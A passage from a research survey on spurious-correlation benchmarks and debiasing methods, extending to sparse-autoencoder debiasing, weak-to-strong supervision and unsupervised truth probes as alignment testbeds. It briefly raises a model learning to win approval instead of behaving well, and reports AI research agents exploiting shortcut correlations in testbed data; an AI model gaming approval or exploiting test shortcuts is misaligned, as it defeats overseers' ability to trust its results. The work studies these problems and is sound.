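In the example with two features, a method that makes a classifier ignore the spurious feature loses about four points if the correlation weakens somewhat, gains about four if it weakens a lot, and gains 34 if it reverses. The method removes the classifier's reliance on the feature equally well in all three cases. A successful method will therefore show a large gain on a dataset built with a reversed correlation, which can exaggerate its value for users who face a milder shift. On natural data with a mild shift, the same method looks useless even if it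 would prevent a serious failure elsewhere. IRM's mixed results on DomainBed fit this pattern.

A lack of gains on natural data is hard to interpret. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialized algorithms can learn invariant features despite noisy labels, but finds no clear evidence that this generally improves performance on real datasets with added label noise. As the paper discusses, the theory may need conditions that real data seldom meet. The correlations in those datasets may also have shifted too little for any benefit to appear.

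Pretraining can also hide differences between methods. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* divides DomainBed's test images by how well a pretrained model already matches each image to the name of its class. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. Average accuracy across all the images combines what a method adds with what the model learned in pretraining.

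Stanford HAI's list of the audit's advice includes preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and not relying on averages across datasets. This is sensible for testing whether a method can remove a shortcut. But it also favors benchmarks where debiasing can help, so the gains measured there will overstate what a user should expect in an arbitrary new domain. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions that change a correlation, such as a pandemic. Researchers would still choose which events to study, but they could not set the strength of the shift.

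## Why the same datasets stayed in use

By the end of 2023, researchers could use UrbanCars, Spawrious or the SpuCo datasets instead of Waterbirds and CelebA. Many recent papers still use the two older datasets, partly for good reasons.

### Six recent papers

A sample of six papers from 2025 and 2026 gives an idea of current practice. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate extra images of the kinds that are rare in the training set. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, alter everything in an image except the bird or the hair, so that CLIP can't classify by the surroundings. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, ask whether a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable in the worst group. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, select small training sets, so theirs is a borderline case. Jo and colleagues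 extend group DRO, and Zaazou and Thomas pretrain image models to ignore backgrounds.

| Paper | Waterbirds | CelebA | Other datasets for spurious correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | MetaShift; skin lesions in an appendix |
| Jo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Colored MNIST; altered versions of all three |
| Octadion and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wu and Cai | Yes | Yes | None |
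| Zaazou and Thomas | Yes | No | NICO++, CounterAnimal, their own set of men and women in stereotyped settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Spawrious |

All six papers use Waterbirds, and four use CelebA. Half use only Waterbirds, CelebA, Colored MNIST and altered versions of these. The papers were hand-picked rather than found through a systematic search, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all debiasing papers use Waterbirds. Even in a random sample, six out of six would be compatible with a true share as low as 61%. All six papers study images, so the absence of the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments means little.

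### Concentration across machine learning

Papers in other fields often rely on a few popular datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that use a public dataset use at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers use the same dataset, KITTI. There seems to be no published count for debiasing papers alone.

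Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how this concentration changed over time. They used Papers With Code, a catalog of papers and the datasets they use, and analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image generation. For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

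Here n is the number of datasets, x_i is the number of times papers on the task use dataset i, and x̄ is the average of these counts. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median coefficient across tasks had reached 0.60 by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with a smaller increase in language tasks.

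Waterbirds appears in all six sampled papers, CelebA in four and seven other datasets in one each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.43. Six papers are too few for a reliable figure, and Koch and colleagues left out tasks with fewer than ten papers. The coefficient measures how unevenly use is spread across datasets, so it can be moderate even when every paper uses Waterbirds.

They also measured how often researchers borrow datasets made for another task. In the median task, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of use. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language. Yet in the median task, 62.5% of the different datasets in use were made for that task. Researchers were creating suitable datasets but using them less than the borrowed ones.

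CelebA is a borrowed dataset in this sense, since its makers collected labelled faces for attribute recognition. Koch and colleagues warn that a borrowed dataset may fit its new task badly, though they do not consider borrowing a problem in itself. They also doubt that encouraging people to make more datasets will be enough to diversify dataset use. In their sample, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

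### How old datasets keep their place

Waterbirds is easy to start with because it comes with fixed splits in the WILDS software library and researchers can reuse published training settings. Luo and colleagues took their settings from Sagawa and colleagues, which may have preserved a weak baseline. Their ERM network scored 44.6% in CelebA's worst group, so their method's 85.7% looks like a gain of 41.1 points. Yang and colleagues, who also used no group labels, got 74.1% by sampling the two classes equally often. Against that baseline, the gain would be 11.6 points.

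The experiments also take little compute. Jo and colleagues ran theirs on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. In their main experiments, Octadion and colleagues computed each image's features once and trained only the last layer, which made 200 training runs practical. When they fine-tuned whole networks, they used five random seeds on Waterbirds but only three on CelebA, whose training set is 34 times larger.

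Reusing a dataset also saves work because researchers can copy scores from earlier papers. Luo and colleagues did this for their competitors' results on Waterbirds and CelebA, and Jo and colleagues did it for most of theirs. Jo and colleagues could therefore list nine other methods on the original datasets. On their altered versions, which had no earlier scores, they ran only four, which they say they chose because these methods use group labels directly, as their own does. Still, anyone who introduces a dataset has to run every competing method again.

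Copying can also spread errors. In Luo and colleagues' table, JTT's average accuracy on CelebA is 88.0% whether or not the tuning used group labels, although its worst-group accuracy differs by about 40 points. Learning from Failure's average is also the same in both cases, at 85.1%. Without group labels, Liu and colleagues selected models by average accuracy, so identical averages are very unlikely. Someone probably copied the averages from the wrong row. The mistake may be older than this table, since Luo and colleagues took the results without group labels from Taghanaki and colleagues.

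Even correctly copied scores may not be comparable. All the results below are for ordinary training with a ResNet-50.

| Paper | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octadion and colleagues | 51.0% | 41.6% | Own runs, last layer refitted |
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 47.7% | Earlier papers |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 44.6% | Own runs |
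| Zhang and colleagues | 80.1% | – | Own runs |

The Waterbirds scores differ by 29 points, more than the gains claimed for most new methods. Octadion and colleagues handle this well by reporting their own scores beside much higher published ones, explaining that they used a deliberately simple training setup and a pooled evaluation set, and basing their main conclusions only on comparisons within their own experiments.

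Researchers who choose other data risk being left out of comparisons. Luo and colleagues compared their method with other image-generating methods only on Waterbirds and CelebA, because all of those methods had results on both. They excluded one method, FFR, partly because its developers had tested it on a different CelebA task, recognizing smiles. Wu and Cai justify using the same two datasets by noting that other researchers commonly do.

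Reviewers probably add to this pressure. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers choose safe benchmarks because reviewers commonly complain that a method "was not evaluated on X or Y dataset". Among papers that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, they found that every one with more than 500 citations used GLUE, a collection of language tasks. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that reviewers caused the pattern, and they did not study reviews of debiasing papers.

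The expectation also makes a flawed dataset hard to correct. Jo and colleagues kept the known label errors in Waterbirds for their main comparison and reported corrected results for only two methods.

Finally, few datasets have group labels, and natural minority groups are expensive to collect. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, while blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA's test set. At that rate, finding 642 blond men would require labeling about 71,000 faces. The makers of a synthetic dataset can choose the group sizes. The shortage is worse for text, and Jo and colleagues left text to future work because the labels they needed are hard to obtain.

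### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method's success depends partly on whether it happens to suit the tasks the field has adopted. They tested this by leaving some tasks out of several collections and ranking the methods again.

SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks. Ranking about 55 models by average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. On Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long sequences, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks listed.

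The rankings of 32 image models on each of 19 visual tasks had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the models' overall ranking. This means that about 80% of model pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% expected for unrelated rankings. Some tasks had negative correlations, so models that ranked higher overall tended to do worse on them.

Debiasing research has the same problem, with fewer tasks to average over. For example, Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++. The choice of test images within a single dataset can matter as much. Jo and colleagues changed CelebA so that blond men never wore glasses in the training set and always wore them in the test set. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

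| Method | Original CelebA | Blond men with glasses at test |
|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA, which trains on blended images | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, using only the training data | 80.7% | 50.3% |

PDE fell from first to fourth, although the task was still to recognize blond hair. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since few blond men in CelebA wear glasses and PDE's results had a standard deviation of 11.2 points. Jo and colleagues also designed the change to resemble the problem their method addresses. Still, every method lost at least 18 points, so a score of about 90% on the original test set is weak evidence that a method can recognize blond hair on men who look different from those in the training set.

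### A narrow set of methods

If a few benchmarks decide which work succeeds, they may also influence which ideas people try. Koch and Peterson (2024) make this argument about AI research as a whole in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews and computational analysis. They trace the field's heavy focus on ever-larger deep learning models, which they call an "epistemic monoculture", to the way benchmarking changed AI research. They credit this focus with great achievements but argue that it has held back work on explainability, ethical harms and energy use.

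*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of evaluation research, describes how a field can keep using the same benchmarks. Benchmarks that reward accuracy suit deep learning, because larger models reliably score higher. Other approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, quickly lost popularity after about 2014. When prestigious venues require a record score, researchers are safest making small improvements to a proven method.

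The argument is plausible for debiasing too, though the evidence is indirect. Methods do well on Waterbirds and CelebA by handling one known cue with two values. Finding any other cue doesn't improve a method's score, even if the method was designed to find unknown cues. But a narrow focus can be productive. Koch and Peterson themselves present AI's record as a challenge to the belief that scientific progress needs basic, exploratory research.

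### The case for shared datasets

Shared datasets let researchers check each other's work. Idrissi and colleagues reran ERM on the same data as earlier studies, so they could show that those studies had undertuned it. With new datasets, nobody could have told whether ERM did better because of the tuning or because the task was easier. Hill and colleagues likewise needed the standard datasets to find out why last-layer retraining had seemed to work without balanced data. Researchers had also found the mislabelled landbirds through years of using the datasets.

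Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, because a field has to study a benchmark closely to learn whether it measures anything useful. They add that large datasets can be expensive to make or require private data such as medical records, so sharing them lets less wealthy groups take part. Dehghani and colleagues, despite their criticism, credit common benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning.

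A familiar dataset can also help answer a new question. Octadion and colleagues studied conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. In one of their tests on Waterbirds, the sets included the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. The usual procedure applies one confidence threshold to all images. Setting a separate threshold for each group raised coverage in the worst group by up to 34.5 points without retraining the model. They could measure coverage by group because Waterbirds already had group labels.

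### When rankings carry over

The strongest support for standard benchmarks comes from ImageNet. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes an experiment with ImageNot, a dataset made to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size and number of classes. People carefully selected the images in ImageNet, while those in ImageNot came from a noisy collection of web images and were chosen only by how closely their captions matched the class. Popular network architectures still ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, with the same relative improvement from each model to the next.

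*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that the success of machine learning benchmarks was unexpected, because statisticians advise restricting access to test sets and machine learning researchers publish theirs online. A flawed benchmark can still identify the better method if its rankings carry over to new data, even if its scores are wrong.

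This reassurance probably applies to debiasing research when researchers are choosing which pretrained network to start from, as Izmailov and colleagues' results with DFR suggest. Even then it has limits, since in Sarridis and colleagues' tests the models that did best on CelebA were mostly not the ones that did best on UrbanCars.

Architectures rank similarly on ImageNet and ImageNot, which share the task of sorting images into many classes, but this finding applies much less to debiasing methods. A better architecture tends to extract more useful information from any set of images, while a debiasing method changes which cues a network relies on. That change helps only if the cue it discourages is misleading at test time, and many methods also need group labels or counterexamples. Moving from Waterbirds to Spawrious or NICO++ can change the number of cues, their strength and how many counterexamples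 are available.

Zhang and colleagues compared eleven ways of choosing 10% of the training images, and their results allow a rough check of whether methods rank similarly on different datasets. The Kendall correlation between the rankings by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and Spawrious works out at 0.38. EL2N, which selects images by the size of a network's errors on them, came ninth on Waterbirds and first on Spawrious. The rankings by ordinary accuracy on two other datasets, one of bird species and one of car models, agreed better, with a correlation of 0.71.

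With half of the training images, the methods' scores were closer together, and the correlations dropped to 0.27 for the first pair of datasets and about zero for the second. This evidence is limited because it comes from one study of methods that select data rather than remove bias. It does suggest that a small lead on one dataset is unlikely to carry over to another, regardless of the score. Many recent leads on Waterbirds are a few points or less.

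Reusing a test set is also riskier with these datasets than with ImageNet. Dehghani and colleagues summarize theoretical work showing that someone who deliberately exploits the results of testing i models on N examples can inflate accuracy by an amount that grows like √(i/N). For the same number of models, that amount is about 17 times larger for CelebA's 180 blond men than for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

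This is a worst case, and studies of machine learning competitions found no significant effect of this kind in classification. One explanation for such results is that test sets with many classes are harder to exploit, but Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes each.

Adding datasets to the standard set would reduce dependence on these two, but it might make the overall ranking of methods less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that the more the tasks in a benchmark differ, the more sensitive its overall ranking is to irrelevant changes, such as adding another model.

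Adding methods to a comparison can change which of two existing methods has the better average rank, even if the accuracy of both stays the same. In an invented example, method A beats method B on two datasets out of three, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Two weaker methods are then added, which lose to both on the first two datasets but come between B and A on the third. A now ranks first, first and fourth, an average of 2.00, which is worse than B's unchanged 1.67.

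## Removing a known bias with interpretability tools

Alignment researchers face a version of the cow and camel problem. If people approve of a model's behavior in training exactly when it behaves well, researchers can't tell from the training data whether the model has learned to behave well or to win approval. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) gives a similar worry as one reason to look for debiasing methods that work without counterexamples, which Group DRO, JTT and DFR all need. Marks and colleagues instead used interpretability tools, which help researchers work out what a network computes internally. To test their method, they planted a spurious correlation in a classifier's training data and tried to remove its effect.

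### Professors and nurses

Bias in Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The task is to predict the profession, and gender is the spurious attribute. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

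The classifier's answers matched the profession for 61.9% of the test biographies and the gender for 87.4%. Gender and profession give the same answer for half the test set and opposite answers for the other half, so these figures imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time on biographies that fit the training pattern and 24.5% of the time on the rest.

On Colored MNIST, networks learn color because it predicts the training labels better than the digit does. Here the two cues are equally accurate, so something else must decide between them. A simplified model suggests what. Suppose that going from professor to nurse shifts the language model's activations by a vector p, and going from male to female shifts them by g. A classifier that compares the average activations of the two training classes learns the direction p + g. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a male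 nurse lies at (p − g)/2, so his score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p-g)\cdot(p+g) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|p\|^2 - \|g\|^2\right)$$

A positive score means "nurse". The classifier follows whichever feature shifts the activations further, so the squared length of the shift acts as the feature's strength. If the profession shift p has length 2 and the gender shift g has length 3, the male nurse scores −2.5 and the classifier labels him a professor. If the two shifts are at right angles, removing the gender shift from his activations raises his score to +2, but removing only half of it raises his score to −0.25, so he is still labeled a professor. A debiasing method of this kind has to find most of the gender signal and leave the profession signal intact.

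### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the gender signal. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger learned list. Researchers hope each feature represents one concept that a person can recognize, which single neurons rarely do.

Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature's activation were zero. Gradients give an approximate answer for many features at once. In this experiment, 67 features had a large enough effect to keep.
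2. Look at the text that activates each of these features most strongly, and at the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A person then judges whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

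"Sparse Feature Circuits" compares SHIFT with several alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing lets a classifier see only how closely a text matches each concept on a list. Two "skylines" use gender labels from the balanced data to find the 55 neurons (in one) or features (in the other) that contribute most to predicting gender, then switch them off. The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with the correct profession labels.

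| Method | Worst group | Matches profession | Matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 41.5% | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 62.9% | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 83.3% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0% | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 93.0% | 49.4% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matches the oracle without any labelled counterexamples. This is impressive compared with DFR, which did worse than ERM on Waterbirds when it had no counterexamples. Retraining on biased data could have brought the gender cue back, but the worst group improved by 13 points.

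The neuron comparison is good evidence that the autoencoder helped. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, and even the neurons picked with gender labels did much worse. The feature skyline is harder to use because at least one of its three scores is probably wrong. With four equal groups, the scores would require an accuracy of about 105% in one group.

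Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a cue that nobody has identified in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because the people judging the features had planted the gender correlation themselves. Gender is also easy to recognize in a list of words. A fairer test would give the features to people who don't know which cue was planted, and would include cues that are harder to name.

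Casademunt and colleagues (2025) use a method called concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions that correspond to unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. The fourth step of SHIFT relies on the same principle, because weighting a feature that is always zero cannot improve a classifier. Both methods require someone to find the unwanted concept and recognize it.

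### A standard metric for autoencoders

SHIFT takes a person's time, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the automated version one of eight measures of autoencoder quality, under the name spurious correlation removal. It uses four pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, with gender as the spurious attribute, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the spurious attribute. The score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off features achieves:

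$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are turned off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' original result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The metric uses average accuracy; the same calculation with worst-group accuracy gives 0.76.

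Automation also changed what the test measures. Karvonen and colleagues choose the features with a second classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute, which requires gender or sentiment labels. They report that people and language models judged the chosen features interpretable and well matched to the concept. But a high score now shows that an autoencoder keeps a known concept in a few separate features, not that a person could use those features to discover an unknown bias, which was the original reason for SHIFT.

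Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that how the designs rank depends heavily on the measure. Developers had mostly judged new designs by how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together, ranked fifth on reconstruction for the Gemma-2-2B model with fewer than 100 active features. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, it was the best at removing spurious correlations and on four other measures. The original ReLU design was the worst at both reconstruction and removing spurious correlations, but with more than 200 active features it was the best at detecting a concept from a single feature.

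Larger autoencoders also reconstructed activations better, but most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations as they grew. A likely reason is that a larger autoencoder splits one concept into many narrower features. If gender is spread over 100 features, switching off the top 20 leaves much of it in place. Karvonen and colleagues also saw the decline when they removed other numbers of features, so the fixed limit of 20 doesn't fully explain it.

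The ranking changed again on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, where Matryoshka lost its advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. That may be true for some of the pairs, but Marks and colleagues got their strong result for professors and nurses on a model less than half the size of Pythia-160M.

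Other researchers soon adopted the metric. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it on Bias in Bios to evaluate combinations of several autoencoders, and *AbsTopK* (2025) uses it to evaluate a new design. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that its training method beats the standard one at every sparsity level on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, the standard method is slightly ahead up to about 110 active features, and the new one leads above that. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active features as a compromise between tasks, so the new method has no advantage on the larger model in much of the recommended range.

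Gains on the original task can also be small once the classifier is retrained. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialized for rare concepts raised SHIFT's profession accuracy on Bias in Bios from 88.5% to 90.2% before retraining, but only from 93.1% to 93.4% after it.

### Comparisons with simple classifiers

These results mainly compare autoencoders with each other. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of their tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders add anything to simpler tools. They collected 113 two-class text datasets and trained probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's activations. Some probes used Gemma-2-9B's activations directly, while others used up to 128 autoencoder features.

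Kantamneni and colleagues imitated how a practitioner would try several methods and keep the best one. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the highest validation AUC, first from five ordinary methods and then from the same five plus the autoencoder probes, and compared the test AUC of the two choices. This avoids the bias toward autoencoders that would come from trying many of them and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

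With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or classes unbalanced, where they might be expected to help more because a few meaningful features leave less room for overfitting. When some training labels were wrong, or the test text differed from the training text, the team could no longer rely on validation data to choose a probe, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases.

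One of the failures resembles a shortcut. A single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it responded to the English words and not to the French translation. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", gave no indication of this, so a person using SHIFT would probably judge such a feature relevant and keep it.

Autoencoders did help the team find a spurious correlation that nobody had planted. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one of the most informative features responded mainly to punctuation. The team then found that the AI text more often ended in a period and the human text in a space. Logistic regression revealed the same problem: when the team ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most to punctuation. The simpler method was therefore sufficient, but the team ran that check after they knew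 from the autoencoder what to look for, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would have noticed the problem as quickly without the autoencoder.

A weak baseline also explains part of an earlier success. Bricken and colleagues found on a single dataset that autoencoder probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when they combined information from every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens. Similarly, JTT's advantage over ERM on CelebA disappeared when Idrissi and colleagues tuned ERM properly.

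Kantamneni and colleagues don't generalize their results to all uses of autoencoders. They list SHIFT among the few cases where autoencoders have helped with a practical task, but note that each study examined one example and that the baselines varied in rigor. Their comparison also gives every probe labelled data for the intended task, whereas SHIFT is for situations where the labels can't separate the intended cue from the spurious one. Better logistic regression can't solve that problem.

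### Detecting and steering concepts

Removing a bias requires both finding a concept in a model and changing the model's behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these two abilities separately on two sizes of Gemma-2. It sampled 500 concepts for each of four model layers from a published list of labels for autoencoder features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

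For detection, a method had to identify whether a text contains the concept. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

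| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

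Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. The method beat the autoencoder features on both tasks, using 144 training examples per concept.

The labels seem to have been a large part of the problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the training examples instead of its published label, the detection AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They also attribute the autoencoders' poor results partly to shallow labels, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. However, choosing a better detector did not improve steering.

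The word counter scored 0.914 on the detection test, almost as high as the best autoencoder feature, even though it ignores word order and has no access to the language model's activations. A language model wrote the examples that contain each concept, and Wu and colleagues note that word counting exploits statistical biases in such text. A high detection score can therefore come from superficial cues in the test data. The steering test doesn't share this weakness, but it depends on another language model's judgment.

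In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal based on better labels. They matched autoencoder features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag if it was active in posts with the tag and inactive in others. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' study, though not as well as prompting. The method also worked on a layer they had not used to develop it.

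This is good evidence that the original test underrated autoencoder features, at least for concepts the autoencoder represents well, but weaker evidence that those features equal LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA scores from Wu and colleagues, who measured them on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old, possibly because the new concepts are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The selection of concepts also matters, because someone removing a particular bias can't choose the 50 concepts that an autoencoder captures best.

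## What a few testbeds can show about alignment methods

The rankings of interpretability tools changed with the task and the model. Experiments on several other kinds of alignment method show the same pattern. Researchers run many of these experiments on testbeds, which are models or tasks built so that researchers know which flaw a method should find or fix.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

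People may be unable to judge the work of models much more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a stand-in for this problem, in which a small language model supervises a large one:

1. Fine-tune a small model on the correct labels for a task. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a large model (the student) on those labels, including the wrong ones.
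3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct labels to see how well it could have done.

The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

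Burns and colleagues describe this as a particularly difficult debiasing problem. The supervisor makes systematic mistakes that nobody has identified in advance, so the student can fit the supervisor's labels either by doing the task or by imitating the mistakes. They tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of tasks, including reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer.

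| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often above 50% for the largest students | Reinforcing the student's confidence in its own answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models are closer in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
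| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without preference labels: about 10 to 20 points more |

Reward modeling is the closest of the three to how companies align chatbots, and plain fine-tuning worked worst there. How well the remedies worked also depended on the task. Intermediate models helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

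Larger student models recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. A researcher who tested only the language tasks would have expected the approach to work better with larger models.

One result resembles the finding behind last-layer retraining. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large models on the weak labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the final activations using correct labels. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 72% for one fitted to the original models and 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to recover from the activations, but recovering them still required correct labels, just as DFR requires balanced data.

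*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) connects the two fields directly. Its theory divides the supervisor's and student's errors into a part caused by noisy labels and a part caused by spurious correlations. The student picks up less of the supervisor's group information when the two models represent that information differently. Small and large language models may differ more in how they represent it than a person and a model trained on human writing do. If so, supervising a large model with a small one would be easier than the problem it stands in for, supervising a model with a person.

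In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after 800 hours of combined work.

The team then tried two of the agents' methods on other datasets, adjusting only the hyperparameters. Both worked on math, but one failed on code because it relied on the large model's answers before training, which were much worse for code. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data, but here the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted the model's own preferences poorly, so this result doesn't rule the method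 out at that scale.

The agents also found spurious correlations in the testbeds. In the math data, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In the code data, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups had more correct solutions. Methods that used these correlations also did well on the test sets meant to differ from the training data, because the correlations held there too. Those test sets were misspecified for detecting these correlations, by Salaudeen and colleagues' definition.

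### Unsupervised probes for knowledge

A probe for knowledge tries to read from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains such a probe without labels. It presents each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". The probe gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimizes the average of

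$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second favors confident answers, so the probe can't just output 50% for everything.

The method assumes that few features other than truth fit this pattern. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits it equally well. A probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions with the feature, and does the reverse for the rest, makes both terms of the loss zero for every question. The loss therefore can't single out knowledge, and the probe that training finds depends on other things, such as which feature is most prominent in the activations.

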